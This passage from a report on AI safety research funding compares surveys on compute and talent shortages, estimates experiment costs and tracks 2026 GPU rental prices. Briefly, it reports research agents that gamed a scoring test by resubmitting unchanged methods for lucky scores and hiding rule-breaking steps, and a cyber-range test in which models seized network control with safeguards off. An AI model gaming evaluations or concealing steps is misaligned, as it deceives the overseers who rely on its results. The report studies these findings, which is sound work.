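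*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports the newest and smallest of the three surveys. In April 2024 the researchers surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, mostly doctoral students, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. They wanted to find out what hardware academics typically have, and then measured how long it takes to pretrain models on it. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest chips. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions a job could not be spread over several machines, which rules out larger models however long the job runs.

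It is easy to read too much into the finding that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. This could reflect a purchase limit like the one in the previous section, if grants forbid such spending or supervisors refuse it. But many universities prefer to own machines because owning costs much less than renting over several years, by Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate. A group that has bought a cluster may not want a cloud budget. Other groups may lack the money for chips, which a grant would supply.

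Of the 50 respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, that figure includes people who thought their cluster was all right as well as those who were unhappy with it. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and these respondents were people who noticed a message about compute and chose to reply.

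| Survey | Respondents | Question about compute | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, July 2021 | 312 NLP researchers, mostly in the Americas and Europe | Unable to run important experiments in the past year? | 57% yes |
| Gelles and colleagues, mainly June 2022 | 533 US AI researchers, 123 of them in part | Rejected a project in the past two years? | 57% at least once |
| Gelles and colleagues, mainly June 2022 | The same | Revised a project in the past two years? | 76% at least sometimes |
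| Khandelwal and colleagues, April 2024 | 50 academics in several countries | Satisfied with the institution's cluster? | 66% at 3 out of 5 or lower |

The surveys largely agree on how common the shortage is. In each of the first two, 57% of respondents had run into it, though the matching figures are a coincidence because the questions and periods differ. Gelles and colleagues reached a more relaxed conclusion because they also asked about talent and data, which caused trouble more often. The other two teams asked only about compute, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that talent comes first. If Lee and colleagues had asked respondents whether they had ever lacked a collaborator or a suitable dataset, more than 57% might well have said yes.

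The remaining difference probably comes from who answered. The CSET respondents included many who worked on computer vision, robotics or reinforcement learning. Language researchers had begun to depend on large pretrained models by 2021, and Gelles and colleagues mention language modellers as a group whose needs may be unusual. Since most experimental safety research now studies language models, the two smaller surveys may be a better guide to how often safety researchers run short of compute, though they don't show whether these researchers run short of something else first.

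None of these surveys is recent. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still relied on the 50 responses from April 2024 to describe the resources academics have. They call for new surveys and interviews, and suspect these will show that lack of time is a large part of the problem. They say professors at universities with few administrators spend much of their time on budgets, compliance and failed proposals. If so, some researchers who report a lack of staff or compute may be short of time.

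### What is known about safety researchers

No one has surveyed a representative sample of AI safety researchers on how their need for compute compares with their need for money, colleagues and access to models.

Surveying technical AI safety researchers would not be a big undertaking. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts their number at about 600 full-time workers, twice as many as in 2022, with another 500 in non-technical work. Answers from about 235 of the 600, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate a percentage to within five percentage points. The difficulty is getting them to answer. If all 600 were invited and one in ten replied, the 60 replies would give a margin of error of about 12 points, even if those who replied were typical.

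For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI safety and security experts between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written prominent papers, and 53 took part, a response rate of about 10%. The experts rated research areas from a list of 105 on how much each would reduce severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. (The lead author is a different O'Brien from the one who worked on *Deep Ignorance*.)

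All but one of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 out of 5 or better on both measures, so nearly everyone thought more money would achieve something. A few areas looked important but too hard for $10 million, including several kinds of computer security and understanding how language models reason. Each of these ratings comes from only three to nine people. The question also left open what the money would buy, so an expert who imagined hiring ten colleagues could have given the same rating as one who imagined buying a cluster of H100s.

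The experts could also write in what they saw as the main obstacle in their area. Of the 31 who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five named a lack of funding for top talent, though five comments are too few to rank the obstacles. These five thought that the right people existed but that nobody was paying enough to get them, so their answer concerns both money and people. Another respondent, writing about how to forecast the abilities of future models, wanted support to go toward giving independent researchers and university groups access to the most advanced models. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend both subsidised access and programmes to train talent.

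A larger and more recent survey concerns research with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become dependent on chatbots. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of whom did mainly technical work, and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly from attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average as a barrier to such studies, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. The list did not include compute, which such studies need little of.

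The interviews show a selection effect opposite to the one in the CSET survey. One researcher had fully planned a study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but lost a major grant and could not find the estimated $300,000 it needed. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, and described a colleague who was running large studies with human subjects but wanted to go back to building benchmarks, because a few months' work would give a good result. For these people computational work is the cheaper option, and shortages of money and time push them toward it. The $1,000 figure is one person's estimate and presumably describes papers that query finished models or use small ones, since it would have covered little of the cost of *Deep Ignorance*.

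Bo and colleagues therefore identify a part of safety research that is limited by funding and that free GPU-hours would not help. They can't show how large that part is. Their respondents said they would value doing more human research than they currently do, but people who agree to take a survey about human research are more likely than others to think well of it.

### The shortage of senior people

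Employers have been asked about constraints more often than researchers have, and they mostly talk about staff. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that many talented juniors were trying to enter the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to hire can add only as many juniors as its senior staff can supervise. So it hires people who can work alone from the first day and turns away others who might have become good researchers with a year or two of guidance.

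On this account, the shortage is specifically of experienced researchers, so "talent" is too broad a term for it. A grant for five junior salaries would do little for a group whose one senior researcher already supervises as many people as she can. More computing time would also do little if nobody experienced is free to decide which experiments should use it. AI agents may be worsening the shortage. Interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of the agents than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it.

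By contrast, some large organisations had room for more people but were held back by internal limits on headcount, which neither donors nor national computing centres can change.

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on an earlier round of 31 interviews, reports that the leading AI companies wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog of experiments. This suggests that people were scarcer than chips at those companies, at least in early 2024. University groups and small nonprofits may be in the opposite position.

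These interviews have several limitations as evidence. MATS Research chose the organisations and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. One person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. The subject was hiring, so a shortage of people was the answer most likely to come up, and a manager who badly needed GPUs had little occasion to say so. MATS also raises money to train people for the field, which gives it an interest in the conclusion, though a shortage of mentors is not the most convenient finding for a programme that trains junior researchers. Much of what the field has published about its hiring needs comes from MATS or relies on its interviews, so there are fewer independent observations of a talent shortage than articles reporting one.

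Some evidence also suggests that employers contribute to the shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and other professions, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change of their lives. Few of them could have supervised interpretability research right away. But MATS's interviewees said that having worked with a candidate, or knowing someone they trusted who had, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This preference makes experienced outsiders look scarcer than they are.

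### The one attempt to ask about compute

Someone did once ask safety researchers directly. The post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, on the forum LessWrong, invited them to fill in a ten-minute form. The author wanted to know whether there was enough demand for an independent organisation that would run a shared cluster for university groups and individual researchers. The post contains no results. (A commenter's yardstick for an expensive purchase is a single A100, the chip that preceded the H100, so the answers would be out of date by now in any case.)

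The argument for the cluster is still useful because it hardly mentions the price of chips. The author wrote that groups outside industry were spending many hours maintaining small numbers of servers, applying for compute grants, and setting up their software again each time they changed systems. Universities made it hard to buy equipment and to pay engineers what they could earn elsewhere. An outside organisation could pay better wages and spread the work over many users. The proposal would therefore have supplied largely engineering and administration. The author was unsure about demand, since some groups already had access to large university clusters, and knew of nobody willing to run the proposed one.

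One commenter thought that building a cluster would be a mistake because Google was already lending researchers large amounts of free time on its AI chips, and much of it went unused. To use the chips, researchers still had to pay for ordinary cloud services such as storage. He said plenty of people could not afford $500 a month for these services, even to get more than $50,000 a month of free computing. He suggested that a donor who wanted to help alignment researchers should pay the researchers' cloud bills.

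## Cost records: what safety experiments cost beside salaries

The $500 a month that some alignment researchers could not find for cloud services comes to $6,000 a year, which is small beside a salary. Other experiments cost more than the salaries of the people who run them. Few researchers publish full accounts, but many state which chips they used and for how long, so readers can estimate the cost by assuming an hourly price. At $3 an hour for an H100, the price assumed for the invented team, and $4 for an H200, a later chip with more memory, safety experiments cost from about $2 to well over $100,000.

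### Experiments on finished models

The sycophancy test of 10,000 queries is about as cheap as an experiment gets. If each question and its answer total 500 tokens, and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the test costs $50. Running it on a dozen models at that price would cost $600, which is within the $1,000 limit that the researcher gave Bo and colleagues for a computational paper.

Fine-tuning a small model can be cheaper still. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten faults in open-weight models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception and readiness to obey disguised harmful requests. Each method could use one H200 for about half an hour, which costs $2. The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy, for about $440 of chip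 time, and 1,660 methods against all ten faults, for about $3,300. These sums exclude the time needed to score the trained models. Training a small model to show a fault, so that others can study it, should cost about the same, because the cost depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, and hardly at all on what the text teaches.

Reinforcement learning costs more. The model produces many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the answers takes most of the chip time. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project led from Berkeley, used this method to make a model with 1.5 billion parameters better at mathematics. The training took 3,800 hours on A100 chips, which its developers priced at about $4,500. The project studied capabilities, but a safety researcher testing whether such a model learns to cheat its scoring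 program would pay a similar amount for each full run.

The cost of interpretability tools depends mainly on how many the researcher wants. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" that people can try to interpret. To train one, a researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activity in one layer. With a 2-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, this step takes roughly 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, or about three hours on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion a second. Training the autoencoder adds a little more, so the total is perhaps $20.

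Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 autoencoders that covers every layer of two models and some layers of a third. Producing them took over a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google used its own chips, but the same work would take about 44,000 H100-hours and cost around $130,000. Anyone can download the autoencoders, so a student who studies those models doesn't have to pay to produce them.

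### Why a $168 test can cost far more to build

Agents that work for hours use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. An agent starts with a computer connected to the network but no password, and must gain administrator control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, which cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

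Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model completed 12 runs and the older one 11. Multiplying each count by the median cost gives a total of about $6,700 for the successful runs. A third model failed every attempt, and its runs would add to that total.

The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* in The Straits Times. One engineer on $250,000 a year would cost $104,000 over that time, the same as 620 runs at the median price. More than one person must have worked on it. SpecterOps, a security company, helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design.

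The run costs so little because the $168 covers only the model's tokens. It excludes the labour of making the network resemble a real one, closing off easy routes and keeping the agent from reaching the internet. It also excludes the labour of reading what the agents did to find mistakes in the setup. In Zero Energy, for example, a mistake in the router's settings let the models contact internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

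Building costs matter more because AISI cannot use the same network for years. The models solved it the first time AISI used it, and a test that every new model passes can no longer show which is more capable. As AI progresses faster, testers have to build new tests more often, which requires skilled engineers more than computing time. Even with $168, an outsider could not have repeated the test, because the models ran with their safeguards switched off.

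Limiting tokens to save money can also make a result misleading. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears and how hard a task it can solve. A poorly funded group that stops each run early may conclude that a model can't do a task when it only needed a longer run. AISI has released a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which would save a small group money without cutting individual runs short.

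### Pretraining on university hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues' main example in 2024 was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs for three days. The researchers found that a machine with four A100s, costing about $85,000, could train the same model in 18 days, compared with 41 days using ordinary settings.

The difference came from software. The team converted the model into faster code and tried several ways of fitting it into the chips' memory, such as recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, or dividing the model's working data among the chips. The memory-saving methods normally slow training, but they let the chips process more text at once, which often more than made up for the slowdown. On average, the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one. For Pythia-1B, the better settings saved 23 days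 on four chips, or about 2,200 A100-hours, so good engineering could replace a fair number of GPUs.

The team extrapolated the training times from a few timed steps on random data, so the estimates don't allow for crashes, queues or colleagues who need the same machine.

The price of the machine also overstates the cost of one experiment. If the machine runs continuously for four years, 18 days is 1.2% of its life, which comes to about $1,050 of the $85,000, plus electricity and someone to look after it. A group without a machine has to pay the full $85,000 up front or rent. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the price of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Over five years, buying works out to about $0.57 per chip per hour and renting to about $1.86, before electricity and staff. Buying saves less if the chips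 are often idle.

These results are now dated, and the H100 is no longer the newest chip. On H100s, the same training run takes about 770 hours by the team's measurements, or $2,300 in rental costs. Researchers can also download much better small models than Pythia-1B, so they need to pretrain only when their question is about pretraining. Coding agents can probably do much of the search for fast settings, which used to need a patient specialist.

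Research on pretraining remains expensive. According to the measurements, training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia on about 300 billion tokens takes 32 days on eight H100s. The *Deep Ignorance* models were the same size but were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each would have taken roughly 11,300 H100-hours and cost $34,000. The experiment needs at least one model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data, so it would cost at least $68,000.

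The 2,880 H100-hours of filtering would add about $8,600, a quarter of the price of training one model. Filtering needed far less computation than training, but a rented chip costs the same while it waits for data.

| Work | Example | Computing used | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model once | One method from Chen and colleagues | 0.5 H200-hours | $2 |
| Questions through a paid interface | Sycophancy test (invented) | 5 million tokens | $50 |
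| Long agent evaluation | One run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 73.1 million tokens | $168 |
| Fine-tuning many times | 221 methods against sycophancy | 110 H200-hours | $440 |
| Pretraining a small model | Pythia-1B | 770 H100-hours | $2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 |
| Pretraining with altered data | Two *Deep Ignorance* models | 22,500 H100-hours | $68,000 |
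| Large set of interpretability tools | Gemma Scope | Equivalent of 44,000 H100-hours | $130,000 |

The type of work only roughly predicts its cost. Reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took more than twice as many A100-hours as pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, and the cheapest interpretability tool costs less than the sycophancy test.

Most of these figures also leave out the cost of the attempts before the successful one. Cunningham and colleagues cited an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its compute for final runs in 2024. If a safety group did the same, its total compute bill would be ten times the cost of its final runs. The multiple may be much lower for small groups, because they can't afford as many attempts.

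### What fellowships spend on computing and on people

AI safety fellowships publish compute budgets alongside pay, which university departments rarely do. Anthropic offered fellows who started in May and July 2026 pay of $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000 in pay and $180,000 in compute. The compute budget is the same for fellows who start in January 2027.

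In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute over 12 weeks. For autumn, it kept the stipend at $5,000 a month and doubled the compute budget to $8,000 a month. For winter 2027, it offers $6,400 a month in pay and up to $16,000 in compute for fellows in technical subjects. Constellation, a nonprofit with a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which pays $8,400 a month and budgets about $15,000 in compute for each fellow who does experiments.

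| Fellowship | Pay per month | Compute per month | Compute per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0.80 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | $16,700 | $15,000 | $0.90 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | Up to $8,000 | Up to $1.25 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $1.60 |
| Astra Fellowship | $8,400 | $15,000 | $1.79 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 | Up to $2.50 |

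OpenAI also has a fellowship, with a stipend, mentors and what it calls compute support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives no amounts, but explains that fellows receive API credits and no access to the company's internal systems. These credits pay for queries to OpenAI's models but not for the chips a researcher would need to retrain an open-weight model or examine its internal states.

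The ratios in the last column look high partly because stipends are low. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, and none of the programmes counts mentors' time. An experienced researcher on $250,000 a year with an Anthropic fellow's compute budget of $180,000 a year would have $0.72 of computing per dollar of pay. That compute budget is three times the $60,000 per researcher that the invented team spent on chips, so the team's budget looks modest for experimental safety work in 2026.

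A fellow may also spend much less than the budget allows. Some of the money may return to Anthropic, since its fellows can spend their budgets on queries to its own model, Claude.

At $3 an hour, $15,000 a month pays for 5,000 H100-hours, enough to run nearly seven H100s continuously. That is far more than the typical academic had in the 2024 survey, but the fellow still could not repeat *Deep Ignorance*. Her $60,000 for four months would buy 20,000 H100-hours, enough for only one of the two models she would need.

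In its announcement for winter 2027, MATS calls AI safety one of the most "talent-constrained" challenges, yet within a year it quadrupled the maximum compute budget per fellow and raised the stipend by 28%. Spending more on compute is consistent with a shortage of talent if compute helps fellows get more out of their mentors' limited time. A larger donation or higher chip prices could also explain the increase. But MATS offers up to $8,000 a month for compute even to non-technical fellows, who presumably train few models. This suggests that a good part of the new money is for AI agents and other paid models.

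### One project, line by line

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing flattery from training text makes a model less sycophantic. She pretrains two models of Pythia-1B's size, one on ordinary text and one on text without the flattery, and fine-tunes each in 100 half-hour runs to see whether the difference lasts. She uses a commercial model to grade 200,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each, and a coding agent for 500 hours at $4 an hour. She is paid Anthropic's rate for fellows for 17 weeks, and budgets as many GPU-hours for trial and failed runs as for the runs she will publish.

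| Item | Quantity | H100 at $3 an hour | H100 at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 17 weeks | $65,450 | $65,450 |
| Pretraining two models | 1,536 H100-hours | $4,608 | $9,216 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 H100-hours | $300 | $600 |
| Trials and failed runs | 1,636 H100-hours | $4,908 | $9,816 |
| Grading | 200 million tokens | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Coding agent | 500 hours | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $79,266 | $89,082 |

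Doubling the price of chips raises the cost of her project by 12%. If her grant is fixed, she can absorb the increase by finishing two and a half weeks early. A funder who pays her salary therefore covers most of the project's cost.

If she doubts that findings on such small models carry over to larger ones, and pretrains two models of the *Deep Ignorance* size instead, the pretraining cost rises to about $67,600. With everything else unchanged, the project costs $142,000 at $3 per H100-hour and $215,000 at $6, an increase of 51%. Even all 17 weeks of her time would not cover the difference, so she would have to train smaller models.

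Both budgets omit her supervisor, her desk and university overhead. Including them would make chips a smaller share of the total. Both budgets also hold the prices of grading and the coding agent constant. Companies run those models on chips too, so a lasting rise in chip prices might raise both bills.

### When an agent does the research

A coding agent at $4 an hour is a small part of that budget because the researcher is still paid to plan the work and interpret the results. In some recent projects, agents have done most of the planning and interpretation, and the money that would have paid people has gone to computing.

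In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this on an alignment problem. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the strong model as good as it would have been with correct labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means the mistakes did no harm.

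In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for tokens and model training.

The people's week would have cost about the same. Chen and colleagues pay human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate two people working seven eight-hour days earn $16,800. The difference is in who receives the money, since nearly all of the $18,000 went on computing of one kind or another. (The human week must have used some chips too, and people built the environment in which the agents worked.)

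The agents' advantage was smaller outside the test. In the test, they could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which rewards persistence and invites cheating. Wen and colleagues applied one of the best methods to a larger Claude model, using the company's own training systems, and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and if so, people would again have to do the remaining work.

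The later project on ten faults was cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, but this covers only tokens, while the $22 also includes training. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours, so the tokens for one fault cost up to about $960. If each agent kept an H200 to itself throughout, the chips would add another $960, bringing a full search for ways to reduce one fault to about $1,900, plus the cost of the agents that surveyed the literature and checked the code.

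For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, which could have cost up to $33,600 at $150 an hour. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent records they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

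So far this works when a program can score the result. Wen and colleagues expect the main obstacle in alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations, which for now takes experienced people. Zero Energy suggests how much of their time that can take. For problems that already have a good scoring method, however, a dollar of computing can replace a dollar of wages fairly directly, and a researcher with a large compute budget can run far more experiments than she could by hand.

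Automation also makes research more sensitive to the price of computing. An agent that runs all year at $22 an hour costs $193,000, close to the $200,000 annual rate of an Anthropic fellow's pay. If chip and token prices doubled, the agent would cost $385,000, while the fellow's pay would stay the same.

The new bill is partly for tokens and partly for chips, and donated computing time covers only some of it. GPU-hours on a national supercomputer can train the small models and run an open-weight agent, but they can't run Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its parameters. A group that wants the agents from either project therefore needs cash or credits from Anthropic.

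## Market records: how far money could buy computing in 2026

The costs in the previous section assume that anyone can rent an H100 for $3 an hour. That price is about right for 2026, but in the spring many suppliers had no chips left to rent, so people with the money could not always get one.

### Rents by chip

In January an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour, according to figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) from the price-data company Silicon Data. By August the price was near $3. On 21 November it was $3.10, according to Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, which also lists chip prices.

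Rents for the H200 and the B200, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, rose much faster on some measures. Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rises from January to late October of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, using data from Ornn, a start-up that tracks completed rentals. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Ornn's price for an H200 was $6.53 an hour in late November. That is well above the $4 assumed in the previous section, but a half-hour fine-tuning run would still cost only $3.27.

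The rise was uneven. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which draws on the same data, reports that H100 and B200 prices fell by about a quarter in the first three months and recovered from April. The H200's price jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then climbed again into October.

### Why published prices differ

Published hourly prices for a B200 differ widely. Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz (2026), but Silicon Data already put the price just under $5 in January. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead tracks the price of an H100 on a one-year contract, using a survey of more than 100 suppliers, buyers and sellers.

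| Chip | Measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100 | Silicon Data | Just under $2 (January) | $3.10 (November) |
| H200 | Ornn | $2.03 (early March) | $6.53 (late November) |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (late April) |
| B200 | Silicon Data | Just under $5 (January) | $6.94 (November) |

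Part of the difference comes from the length of the rental. Providers rent out most chips on contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. Contract and hourly prices can move in opposite directions, and apparently did in early 2026, when Ornn's H100 price fell while one-year contracts became more expensive.

Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two hourly rates from mid-October. The $2.74 rate comes from completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds and gives more weight to large deals. The median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 suppliers, was $3.53. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, but a small group with no bargaining power should probably budget for something nearer $3.53.

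The choice of supplier matters even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and as much as $12.29 at the largest clouds. UC San Diego waives overhead on cloud computing from Amazon or Microsoft, but unless its contracts with them include a large discount, a researcher may spend less by paying the overhead and using a cheaper supplier. Even with overhead at the University of Connecticut's rate of 62.5%, an hour priced at $3 comes to $4.88.

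Some of the firms that publish prices also have a stake in the market. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn also brokers short-term rentals, while Silicon Data pools about 100 sources and does not broker. In late May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cited Ornn's data as showing a 63% rise in the H100's price in a month. Silicon Data's index rose only modestly, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide. A supplier's quote would be more useful for writing a budget than either firm's data.

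### Sold out at the listed price

Prices can stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that suppliers of on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, set a price and seldom change it. When demand rises, they run out of chips first and raise the price later. An index of completed rentals doesn't reliably show a shortage either, because it leaves out everyone who looked for chips and found none.

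In the spring, SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had nothing available. Some large suppliers had stopped renting out single servers, which normally hold eight chips, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips, so it probably hears more from buyers who are having trouble than from those who aren't.

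Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo describe the same shortage in *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers*, published by The Information. They found that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting chips to their own teams and their bigger customers. Start-ups with money from leading investors were struggling to get chips, which suggests that a lack of funds was not the only problem.

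According to Longport's *算力 “阶级森严”?*, an account of that report, Microsoft had begun requiring customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for at least a year. Customers who wanted older chips waited weeks or months. Microsoft also tracked how much its pay-as-you-go customers used their chips, and could withdraw access if servers were idle for even a few hours.

The best-documented case is less clear-cut. Krea, a start-up that makes image-generation models, had rented several hundred Blackwell chips at $2.80 an hour and wanted more. Digital Today reports that some sales representatives could not be reached at first, then quoted much higher prices and demanded a three-year commitment. Krea eventually signed for several hundred chips at about $3.70 an hour, 32% more than before. Paying more did get Krea chips, after a delay, so its shortage was partly a matter of price.

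### Eight chips or a thousand

These restrictions affect a group that wants eight chips very differently from one that wants 1,000. A *Deep Ignorance* model would take 59 days to train on eight H100s, so a group willing to wait could train the necessary two in four months. With 64 chips, training both would take about 15 days. Two models ten times the size, trained on the same amount of text, would take nearly five months on 64 chips and at least nine days on 1,000.

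The group that wants eight Blackwell chips can't meet Microsoft's minimum order. The group that wants 1,000 can, but it has to pay for a year to do nine days' work, which would cost about $32 million at Krea's new price. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters subletting chips they didn't need, but few research groups would want to depend on finding others to rent theirs.

The eight-chip group is also the one affected when suppliers stop renting single servers or sell out of on-demand chips. The rule on idle servers is awkward for researchers too, since they often stop to read results before deciding what to run next. But this group has more alternatives, because it can use older chips, try dozens of small suppliers, or run the work in pieces. Bookings made months ahead are a more serious obstacle for the larger group, because a big training run needs all its chips at once and fast connections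 between them.

The spring shortage probably delayed most of the experiments in the previous section or raised their price, and it may have prevented pretraining on 64 chips until the autumn. This judgement is based on reports about companies, none of which describes a safety group looking for chips. A university might find the contract terms harder to accept than a start-up does, because it can't easily sign a three-year lease on a one-year grant.

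Free credits from a cloud company don't avoid rationing, because they cover the bill without reserving any chips. Longport notes that start-ups using Microsoft's free credits were subject to the same rule on idle servers. Donated computing time avoids rationing only if the donor has set chips aside for it.

### Easing in November

By late November some suppliers were looking for customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which gives more of the report's figures, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in recent weeks. It also gives figures from an event for trading GPU contracts, where 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

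Ornn's prices also fell from recent peaks, by 24% for the B300 (a newer Blackwell chip), 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He expects new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asia to free some capacity for other customers, at least in the short term. He also cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

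Small customers may have gained the most. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* quotes analysts at New Street Research, who think the cut only brings small customers' prices close to what large ones already pay. Even if they are right and the wider market isn't collapsing, a safety group that wants a few dozen chips still benefits. SpaceX's lowest new price, $10, was still well above Silicon Data's $6.94 for a B200.

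The fall was also uneven. In the week to 28 November, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the H100 and H200 rose as well. On 4 December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 had fallen 10% in November. Parekh and others had treated SpaceX's cut as an early sign of a glut, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, replied to SemiAnalysis that the market was splitting. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, he said blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper where network speed mattered little, while large, well-connected blocks were getting more expensive. Musk gave no figures, and his company both rents out chips and wants to rent more.

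Small rentals seem to have been easy to find by December. On 3 December, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live* showed 82 listings, 24 of them at least 20% below their median price over the previous 90 days. Many were on marketplaces that rent out strangers' machines, which would be unsuitable for storing a collection of texts about biological weapons.

### Buying machines instead

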